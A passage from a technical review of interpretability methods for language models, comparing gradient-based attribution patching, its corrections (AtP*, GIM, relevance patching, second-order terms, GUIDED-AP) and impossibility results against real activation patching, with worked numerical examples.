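and a large value is evidence against an effect of that size. With D = 0.02, s = 0.01 and plenty of samples, they could rule out any effect above about 0.043 with 99 per cent confidence. They do this for every unverified component and report the largest of the bounds. The number of components doesn't weaken the result. If some component did have an effect above the reported bound, the test on that particular component must have gone wrong, which happens at most 1 per cent of the time.

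They tried this on components outside the top 1,024. On a single pair of prompts, where the ranking had missed one large effect, the bound levelled off at the size of that effect fairly early. On a larger set of prompts, where the ranking had missed no large effects, the bound kept shrinking as they sampled more subsets.

The method assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of the separate effects. Kramár and colleagues also work out what happens if it isn't. Let σₙₘ be the non-additive interaction between components n and m. The estimate for n is then, on average,

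(effect of n) + p · Σₘ σₙₘ.

If patching A and B together reduces the total by 4 in the example, then σ = −4 and the estimate for A becomes 2 − 2 = 0, so the method misses A's real effect. With p = 0.1 the estimate for A would be 1.6, but estimates would be noisier because each component would appear in fewer subsets. The test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found this was usually true, and suggested a bootstrap test as a more reliable but slower alternative.

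If these assumptions hold, the researcher has measured effects for the top components and an upper limit on the effect of any single component the ranking missed. The limit doesn't apply to groups. A thousand components with effects of 0.03 each would all fall below a limit of 0.043, yet together they could matter more than all the components whose effects were measured.

It also applies only to the average over the chosen prompts. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on a single prompt, for example because they responded to one name. Averaging makes such components look unimportant. Their experiments cover components, not the edges between them, so a claim that one head feeds another needs its own tests.

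### Scoring connections between pieces of the weights

Verification can show that a component matters and by how much. A separate objection is that even a complete set of accurate attribution scores would not explain how the model computes anything. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) makes this argument about its own attribution graphs.

They studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called parameter subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction v of its input and writes one direction u of its output. Its activation is a = v · x, where x is the input to the matrix. A second network estimates the subcomponent's causal importance g on the given text, a number from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that ablating the subcomponent should make little difference to the output.

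The attribution from a source s to a target t is

attr(s → t) = Dₛₜ · aₛ · gₛ.

Here Dₛₜ is the derivative of the target's activation with respect to the source's, with gradients stopped at every other subcomponent, so the backward pass treats those subcomponents' activations as constants. The first two factors multiply to give the usual gradient times activation. The third removes subcomponents that are active but unnecessary to the model on this text.

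Stopping gradients separates direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose A = 2, B = 3A and C = A + 2B, so B = 6 and C = 14. The ordinary derivative of C with respect to A is 7, because it includes the route through B. Multiplying it by A's value gives A a score of 14. B's score is 12, so the total is 26, which counts the route through B twice. With the gradient stopped at B, the derivative for A is 1 and its score is 2. The scores now add up to 14, the value of C, and each edge in the graph stands for one direct connection. Looking only at neighbouring layers would miss some direct connections, because the residual stream lets a subcomponent act directly on a target many layers later.

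Bushnaq and colleagues add up the scores for each pair across the dataset, then divide the total by the source's total causal importance and by the typical size of the target's activation. This lets them compare pairs even when some sources are important more often than others and the targets differ in scale.

### What one number per edge leaves out

For Bushnaq and colleagues, a full explanation of a behaviour would be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the model's own. An attribution graph cannot be run as such an algorithm, because it records how strongly one activation influenced another but not the function that connects them. Computing the output still requires the original model.

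Two small models illustrate the problem. In both, a target t depends on two activations, s = 2 and q = 3. The first model multiplies them, so t = s × q. The second adds them with weights, so t = 3s + 2q − 6.

| Change | t = s × q | t = 3s + 2q − 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Set s to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set q to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise s to 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Raise s to 4 and q to 6 | 24 | 18 |

In both models the slope is 3 for s and 2 for q, so all four attributions are 6. They are exactly right, since setting either activation to zero lowers t by 6. Checking each component separately, even perfectly, therefore could not distinguish the models, although one multiplies s and q and the other takes a weighted sum of them.

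The objection is weaker for edges into the query, key and value matrices and the first matrix of each MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the inputs to these matrices are linear combinations of earlier subcomponent activations, apart from a normalisation step. Dividing the score by the source's activation and importance therefore comes close to giving the actual function. The objection is stronger for edges into the second matrix of an MLP and the output matrix of an attention layer, because these come after neurons or attention weights, where one activation can change the effect of another.

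Bushnaq and colleagues give some reasons to hope that these nonlinear relationships are manageable. Unrelated circuits in the same MLP would disrupt each other if they interacted, so training should discourage such interactions. A rough measure of how often subcomponents act strongly on the same neurons suggests that much of the interaction occurs within related groups or comes from a few subcomponents. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

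Anthropic's graphs with frozen attention are closer to a model that a researcher could run. Each feature's input is a known weighted sum, so a researcher could compute the stand-in model's output on the one prompt it was built for. But a new prompt would need new attention patterns and error terms, which come from the original model.

Bushnaq and colleagues still consider attribution graphs useful as "a basic picture of how information flows". In one case study, they used the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The largest positive attribution to that prediction came from a subcomponent in the last attention layer. When they ablated it, the model's top prediction became "his". They followed the largest scores backwards to a subcomponent in the first MLP that is active on female names, among other things, and then to the word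 "princess".

In another case, the model gave the correct closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Separately ablating the two subcomponents with the largest attributions lowered this to 0.158 and 0.243. The model shifted probability to other symbols, including closing brackets of the wrong type. This suggests that the two subcomponents help to select the type of bracket, while other parts of the model indicate that something needs closing. The researchers used the attributions to choose which subcomponents to ablate, but the evidence about their role came from the model's predictions after ablation.

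### Impossibility theorems for input attribution

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about methods that score a model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a loan application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a popular group of these methods can do no better than guessing on some simple questions.

Let f be the model, x the input to explain, and Φⱼ the score of feature j. The methods also use a baseline, which is either one comparison input or a distribution over several. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

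- Completeness, now with a baseline that can be a distribution: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average of f over it.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the score of feature j is the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients is linear as well as complete, and so is SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory.

The user wants to know how the output behaves as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value xⱼ. Take any two candidate behaviours, g₀ and g₁, such as rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions about the setting:

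- Feature j can take any value in some interval that extends beyond xⱼ ± δ, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling inside that interval but outside xⱼ ± δ.
- For each of g₀ and g₁, the class of possible models includes every function that equals it within δ of xⱼ, whatever the other features are, and that is piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere.

When g₀ and g₁ are piecewise linear, ReLU networks of modest size can represent the functions that the second assumption requires.

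Now consider any test that sees only the attributions and has to choose between g₀ and g₁. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models that follow g₀, that it correctly chooses g₀. Its sensitivity is the same for g₁. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip scores ½ on both and already reaches this limit, so no such test has a better worst case than guessing.

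The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave differently. In a simple version with one feature, x, the baseline is 0 and the current value is 2. One model is f(x) = x/2, which rises everywhere. Another is 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that, so it is falling at x = 2. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires both scores to be 1. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

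A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on changed inputs to answer it.

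Later work gives further reasons not to rely on general properties of this kind. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to give similar scores, so agreement between two of them would be weak confirmation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated.

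### Do the theorems apply inside a model?

Researchers can, in principle, use integrated gradients to score the activations at one layer, because those activations are inputs to the rest of the network. Even if the method's assumptions hold for that part of the network, a positive score doesn't establish that turning a feature up slightly will strengthen the behaviour. Anyone who wants to steer a model by adjusting features should test the adjustment directly.

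However, the theorem does not cover most claims about patching. Plain attribution patching is not complete, as the ramp example showed. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes, which complete and linear methods can't. This result doesn't justify attribution patching, which uses the gradient to predict the effect of a large change, replacing an activation with the one from another prompt.

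Bilodeau and colleagues also ask a different question, about how the model behaves near the current value, using a baseline that may be far from it. In activation patching, the researcher wants to know the effect of the baseline value itself. Integrated gradients gives exactly that effect when only one component changes, but not when several change together. In the earlier example of M = p × q, it gives each activation a score of ½, although patching either one alone has no effect.

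A worst-case result for a whole class of models is also little evidence of how often the scores are wrong in one trained model. Hanna and colleagues' integrated-gradients edge scores correlated strongly with the results of real patching, so they were much better than guesses. The theorem covers tests that use only the attributions, so it doesn't apply once a researcher patches the top-ranked components. Kramár and colleagues' verification step is in effect what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

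### More than one explanation for the same network

A circuit that passes every test of faithfulness might not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using identifiability, a concept from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for a fixed behaviour.

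They trained networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could list the possible circuits and test them all. They examined two strategies:

- Find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. A perfect circuit gives the same output as the whole network on every input. An interpretation assigns a logical variable to each neuron or group of neurons, and it is valid if the variables follow from one another in the same way as the activations do.
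- Choose an algorithm first and look for neurons that implement it. The test is to swap activations between inputs and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Neither strategy produced a unique explanation. The same network contained many perfect circuits, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, and one algorithm could pass it in several places.

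One neuron can have two interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if values above 0.5 count as true, and AND if only values above 1.5 do.

These results already concern internal components, but it is unclear whether they carry over to larger models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so different circuits can easily produce the same outputs on all of them. A language model's behaviour covers far more inputs, which should rule out more candidate circuits, but the model also contains vastly more of them. The experiments don't show which of these matters more. There is some evidence of the problem in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a 150-part graph and a six-part graph could both predict "her" in the princess example, though they reject the smaller one for reasons explained in a later section.

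Two different circuits that pass the same tests may both be real, because a network could contain two working copies of the same computation. It would then be a mistake to call either circuit the whole mechanism, and a gradient ranking would not reveal that mistake. The ranking produces one set of scores, and applying a cut-off to them gives one circuit, without any search for others that would pass the same tests.

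Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If it only has to predict the model's behaviour or let people control it, several explanations can be equally good. The ablation that changed "her" to "his" would count as a success by that standard. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria for people who want a unique explanation, and also point to a framework that requires several complementary tests. The relaxed standard is not enough to show that a behaviour depends on one particular head, because another circuit that works equally well might not include that head.

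## How far gradient estimates depart from real interventions

A gradient estimate becomes inaccurate when the slope of the metric changes between the current activation and the patched one. The error depends on the size of the patch and on how the model processes it downstream.

Attention gives a simple example. Softmax turns a head's query–key match scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, with scores 5 and 0. The weight on the first position is

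s = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 0.993.

Suppose an attention head applies a softmax to two positions with scores of 5 and 0, giving the first a weight of 0.993. Patching the first score to 0 makes the positions equal, so the weight drops to 0.5, a fall of 0.493. The slope of the weight with respect to its own score is s(1 − s), where s is the weight, or about 0.0066 here. Multiplying this slope by the 5-point drop in the score gives a predicted fall of only 0.033, about a fifteenth of the real one. The estimate is too small because the softmax is saturated at the original score, where the weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the score barely affect it.

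The next term of the Taylor series is half the second derivative times the square of the change. The second derivative is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), about −0.0066, so this term adds 0.082 to the estimated fall. The new total of 0.115 is closer to the true effect but still less than a quarter of it.

For the reverse patch, which raises the score from 0 to 5, the gradient instead overestimates the effect. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the gradient predicts a rise of 1.25, which would take the weight to an impossible 1.75. The real rise is 0.493. The second derivative is zero at this point, so adding the second-order term doesn't change the estimate.

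### Which components have large errors

Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with real patches in several models of up to 9 billion parameters. The typical error depended heavily on the kind of component:

| Component | Median error of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4 to 7% |
| MLP neurons, after their nonlinear function | 4 to 6% |
| MLP neurons, before their nonlinear function | 33 to 35% |
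| Whole MLP outputs (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 46% |
| Residual stream | 42 to 45% |

This fits Nanda's finding that the estimates work for heads and fail for the residual stream. The estimates were most accurate for learned features. In two layers of GPT-2 small, estimates for sparse autoencoder features correlated with the real effects at 0.9996 or higher. Each feature is a small part of the stream, so patching one changes the stream only slightly.

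Errors are larger than the medians among the heads that matter most. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects duplicate names in the John and Mary task has a real effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a circuit built from the 20 heads it ranks highest would leave this one out.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues traced the worst underestimates in attribution patching to two causes, and their corrected version, AtP*, has a fix for each.

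Saturated attention is one of them. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. The fix is to recompute the softmax and use the gradient only after that point. For a query, the researcher combines the query from the other prompt with the keys from the current run, computes the new attention weights exactly, and multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights. In the example above, this step would use the true fall of 0.493 instead of 0.033. Any error from later layers remains. Correcting every query and key this way takes less compute than two forward passes.

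The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the metric, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but is −9.99 for the indirect one, an error of 11 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

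AtP* deals with this by running an extra backward pass for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the component's indirect effect passes through just one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum is 10.1, and dividing by 11 (one less than the number of layers, because the component's own layer always gives 0) produces a score of 0.92. This happens to be close to the true effect here, but in general the score is only meant to keep the component from dropping down the ranking.

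There is less evidence for cancellation than for saturation. Kramár and colleagues examined three components whose ranks this fix had greatly improved. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. In the attention results they plotted, which covered one prompt pair, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

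### Softmax redistribution and GIM

A gradient can also be small because the real patch does almost nothing. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If one of the two highest scores is ablated, the softmax moves the weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only ablating both changes it. They call this attention self-repair. It resembles a backup head taking over from an ablated one, but it occurs inside a single head.

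The gradient of the metric M with respect to the score at position j is

∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is how much the metric rises per unit of that weight. If all the positions with sizeable weights carry the same information, their g values are equal and those terms vanish. The remaining terms have tiny weights, so the gradient is close to zero.

Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most important attention weights in several language models. They found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways.

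To deal with self-repair, it divides all the scores by 2 before computing the softmax gradient, which flattens the weights. Take scores of 5, 5 and 0 with the same values as before, and let the metric be the head's output. Here is how much the output falls when one or both of the leading scores go to 0:

| | One score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0.003 | 0.330 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.008 | 0.017 |
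| Gradient formula with flattened weights | 0.095 | 0.189 |

Flattening moves the estimate closer to the effect of changing all the redundant scores together, but further from the effect of changing only one. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question. They assume that a change early in the model will affect all the redundant scores together, and say this may not hold for some inputs and models.

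GIM also holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation constant, as Nanda suggested. Its remaining change, gradient normalisation, applies where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product is 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180, so setting X to 0 lowers it by 180. The slope at X = 3 is 40X = 120, which predicts a fall of 120 × 3 = 360, because the gradient counts X's full contribution once through the query and again through the key. GIM divides by 2, which gives the correct fall of 180.

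Halving the gradient estimate gives the right answer here only because the replacement value is 0. If X goes from 3 to 1, the product falls by 160, but the gradient estimate is 240, and half of that is 120. Edin and colleagues raise a different problem. They call the correction an oversimplification because it assumes that the patched component affects the query and the key equally. The input to a head is a sum of many components' outputs, and one of them may affect only the query. The ordinary gradient estimate is already correct for such a component, so halving it introduces an error.

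However, removing gradient normalisation did more damage than removing the softmax change in most of their tests, which scored input tokens rather than circuits. On one question-answering dataset with Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59 on their measure of how much the answer depends on the top-ranked tokens. The score fell to 0.09 without gradient normalisation, 0.37 without the constant scaling factor and 0.53 without the softmax change.

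On the MIB circuit benchmark, GIM's area under the faithfulness curve averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. Averages above 1 mean many circuits outperform the full model. On MIB's other measure, which penalises this, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM separates helpful components from harmful ones better, which would explain both results.

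Zhang and Wang compared GIM with plain attribution patching on the five heads with the largest real effects, and GIM estimated the effect of a single patch less accurately for 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. This is expected of a method designed to estimate joint changes, so a GIM score isn't suitable evidence for a claim about what happens when one head changes by itself.

### Relevance patching

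*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. That method works backwards from the output, dividing it among each layer's inputs by rules intended to keep the total constant. Relevance patching multiplies the resulting coefficient by the change in the component's activation, and takes the same number of passes as attribution patching.

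Most of the rules treat part of a nonlinear operation as a constant. The rules hold the scaling factor in layer normalisation constant and apply the same halving as GIM to products of two quantities. The rule for GELU, a smooth nonlinear function used in many MLPs, shows why this can help. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, the output is −0.17 and the curve is at the bottom of a dip, where its slope is almost zero. Setting x to 0 raises the output by 0.17, but the gradient predicts almost no change. The rule holds Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 constant and correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17.

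The rule is exact when the replacement is zero, but not for other patches. If x changes to 1, the output rises by 1.01, but the rule predicts a rise of 0.40. Applying relevance propagation to activation patching therefore relies partly on the assumption that the rules still work well enough when the replacement comes from another prompt.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching and attribution patching with real patching on 100 pairs of John and Mary prompts and eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. Relevance patching agreed with real patching better than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where the gradient was already known to be poor. The correlation rose most for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. Extreme values have a lot of influence on correlation, so a few wild estimates could account for much of the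 gradient's bad result. Correlation also ignores scale, so 0.956 doesn't show that the scores are the right size.

For sparse feature circuits in Pythia-70M, relevance patching was about as faithful as integrated gradients and required less compute. One of the rules it can use treats attention weights as constants, so, like Anthropic's attribution graphs, it misses changes in where a head attends.

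### Adding the second-order term

GIM and relevance patching change the gradient using rules for particular operations. Zhang and Wang instead compute the second-order term that the estimate leaves out, ½ dᵀHd, where d is the patch and H is the Hessian. If H changes no faster than rate L along the patch, the remainder after that term is at most L‖d‖³/6, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Halving the patch divides the second-order term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

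The full table of second derivatives is far too large to compute, but only its product with d is needed. The software computes the gradient in one backward pass, takes its dot product with d, and differentiates the result in a second backward pass to get Hd. Another dot product with d gives dᵀHd. For the product 20X² above, adding half of dᵀHd to the gradient estimate gives exactly 180 when X goes to 0 and exactly 160 when it goes to 1.

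For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each. The upper bound on the total error then shrinks with the square of K. In the softmax example, the estimated fall was 0.115 with one step. With five steps, starting at scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 0.489, and the true fall is 0.493.

The same quantities also give a warning sign, the reliability score:

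|dᵀHd| / (2 |estimate|).

The score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. For the saturated softmax it is 0.082 / 0.033, or about 2.5, far above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang recommend suspicion. The real error is 14 times the estimate, so the score detects the problem but greatly understates it. For the reverse patch the score is zero, although the estimate is two and a half times too large. The score is a good guide to the error only when the remainder is small compared with the second-order term.

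Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The 0.3 threshold flagged 40 per cent of them, including 89 per cent of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Of the flagged estimates, 36 per cent had errors that large. These figures imply that about 3 per cent of the unflagged estimates did too, compared with 16 per cent of all the estimates. A low score is therefore useful evidence against a large error, but a high score is mainly a reason to check the estimate.

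They also propose saving compute by correcting only the flagged components. It's hard to see how this saves anything for the one-step correction, because the score already contains the second-order term that the correction needs. Flagging makes more sense as a way to decide which components get several steps or a real patch.

### Results by model and task

The main results cover 14 combinations of model and task. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest real effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of real effects. Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time, in ten steps.

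| Model | Task | Gradient | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M | Indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Pythia-410M | Factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
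| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Indirect object | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
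| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

The correction usually reduces the error, except for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, where a single step raised it from 22 to 47 per cent. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the second-order term overshoots. Five steps brought the error down to 18 per cent.

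The factual rows are harder to explain. If a researcher moves only one head along the line, integrated gradients should approach the exact effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. Yet its error is 41 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, and the five-step correction leaves nearly the same error. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, integrated gradients was no more accurate with 35 steps (18.5 per cent error) than with ten (17.3 per cent). Some of the remaining error therefore probably does not come from the shape of the curve. One possible cause is that the researchers ran a different patch from the one the estimates describe.

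The effect on rankings is smaller than the effect on errors. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the rank correlation with real patching hardly changed, but the duplicate-name head rose from 27th to 12th, and the top 20 heads exactly matched those found by patching. On MIB, circuits built from the five-step scores beat those from plain edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings Zhang and Wang tested.

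### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They found that the second derivative of the metric was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own second derivative gave errors above 750 per cent, which is worse than no correction.

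This comparison doesn't fully support their conclusion. Let z be the neuron's input, f its nonlinear function and h = f(z) its output. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the metric with respect to z is

M′(h) · f″(z) + M″(h) · f′(z)².

In the error of the gradient estimate, the neuron's own curvature f″(z) is multiplied by M′(h), the slope of the metric at the neuron's output. That slope varies greatly between neurons and can be positive or negative. Leaving it out would produce a low correlation and bad corrections even if all the error arose at the neuron itself.

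The paper's own measurements suggest that much of the error in gradient estimates comes from the neuron's nonlinear function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35 per cent for neurons patched before this function and 4 per cent for neurons patched after it, and nothing else lies between the two places. The experiment does show that f″(z) is useless on its own as a correction, but that doesn't rule out the function as a source of the error.

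Zhang and Wang use the argument to criticise AtP* and GIM as local fixes. In their comparison on Pythia-410M, the second-order correction cut the error for heads from 4.4 to 1.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 for AtP* and 2.6 for GIM. However, they scored the heads' outputs, whereas the saturation fix in AtP* applies to queries and keys. In the softmax example, that fix recovers the whole change in the weight, while the one-step second-order correction recovers less than a quarter of it.

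### The cost of a second-order correction

Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for both their five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients. Yet they call integrated gradients infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task, and the only second-order correction they run at that size is their own. They explain that their correction can cover every component at once with two backward passes.

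The problem is that this gives a different quantity. If the patches for all the components go into the product together, the result for component i is

dᵢᵀHᵢᵢdᵢ + (the sum of dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ over every other component j).

Only the first of these terms belongs to a patch of component i alone. The others describe joint effects, which can be large, and separating them out takes a product for each component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Wang and a colleague, October 2026) measured these joint terms for the heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. With all 1,152 heads included, their combined size (the square root of their summed squares) was typically 77 times that of the head's own term.

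The same paper reports timings for corrections that treat each component separately. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the five-step correction of 256 neurons took about 169 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. At least for neurons, it may therefore be quicker to patch the whole layer than to correct a few estimates. These timings depend on the implementation, but they suggest that a method shouldn't be judged by its number of passes alone.

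### Learning the error from exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposes a correction called GUIDED-AP that needs less compute. Patching a component reveals its true effect, and therefore how wrong its gradient estimate was. If other components tend to have similar errors, the measurement can improve their estimates too.

On a single prompt, the method patches 64 neurons chosen evenly from those with small, medium and large scores. It adds the median of their errors to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. The median limits the effect of outliers. For example, the median of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.5 is 0.03. The method uses another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores, as in ordinary verification.

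A fair baseline uses the same computing time for verification alone. Against that baseline, GUIDED-AP reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B and by 11 to 24 per cent on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The representative sample matters, because taking the median error from the neurons with the largest scores instead raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on one task.

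The absolute gains are small because the starting point was already good. On the indirect-object task, the total error as a share of the total effect was:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Verification alone | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125 |

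Whether this is worthwhile depends on the accuracy required. To bring the error below 1 per cent on this task, verification alone needs 2,416 patches and takes about eight times as long as GUIDED-AP. On subject–verb agreement, verification alone needs only 32 patches and uses less compute than GUIDED-AP. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP does not bring the error below 1 per cent.

Errors measured on earlier prompts can also be used to correct estimates on new ones. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads across 50 prompts and used them to estimate each head's average error. Correcting for this reduced the error in the heads' average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent, with no patching on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction increased the error by 52 per cent. A correction helps only if it has the same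 sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The researchers chose what to measure by the size of the score, so for some heads the measured errors may have differed from those on other prompts.

Using earlier measurements to choose which estimates to verify is different from using them to correct the estimates. Suppose a head's error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest. Its average error is zero, so adding a constant correction wouldn't help. But the estimate is wrong on every prompt, so the head is a good candidate for patching.

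The learning also requires measurements of its own. Where the correction to averages helps, the researchers project that it saves as many measurements as it used after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned choices of what to verify reach that point after 900 to 24,000 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, the researchers project that verification alone is better in every setting. Many circuit studies use a few hundred prompts or fewer, so the single-prompt version is the relevant one for them.

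### Accurate scores for individual edges

Even a perfect correction would not change the toy table from the first section, because every entry in it already equals the effect of a real patch. An exact score can still be large because of a row effect or a shared direction, so a large score doesn't show that the source has a special connection to that target.

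## Large attributions that belong to one component rather than a pair

An edge score is the dot product of the change in the source's output, d, and the gradient at the target's input, g. Any dot product splits into three factors:

score = (length of d) × (length of g) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between d and g. The length of d produces the row effect, because it is the same for every target, and the length of g produces the column effect, because it is the same for every source. Only the cosine depends on the pair. In the toy table from the first section, A scores 6 at C and −3 at D, but the cosines are 0.89 and −0.95. A is aligned with D at least as closely as with C, and its score at C is larger only because C's gradient is steeper.

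*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's weights into components that each read one direction and write another. It scores a pair by multiplying the source's activation by the match between the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads, then averaging over text. Unlike a ranking by direction match alone, this score accounts for how active the source is. But it also brings back the row effect, because doubling a source's activation doubles every score in its row.

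### A worked table

Suppose three sources have sizes 10, 2 and 1, three targets have sensitivities 3, 2 and 1, and each score is size times sensitivity. The rows are then (30, 20, 10), (6, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 1), and no source has a special connection to any target. Now give source 3 a real link to target 3 by raising that score from 1 to 7:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
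| Source 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Source 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Source 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Column total | 39 | 26 | 19 | 84 |

A ranking by raw score puts the link fourth, behind all three of source 1's scores.

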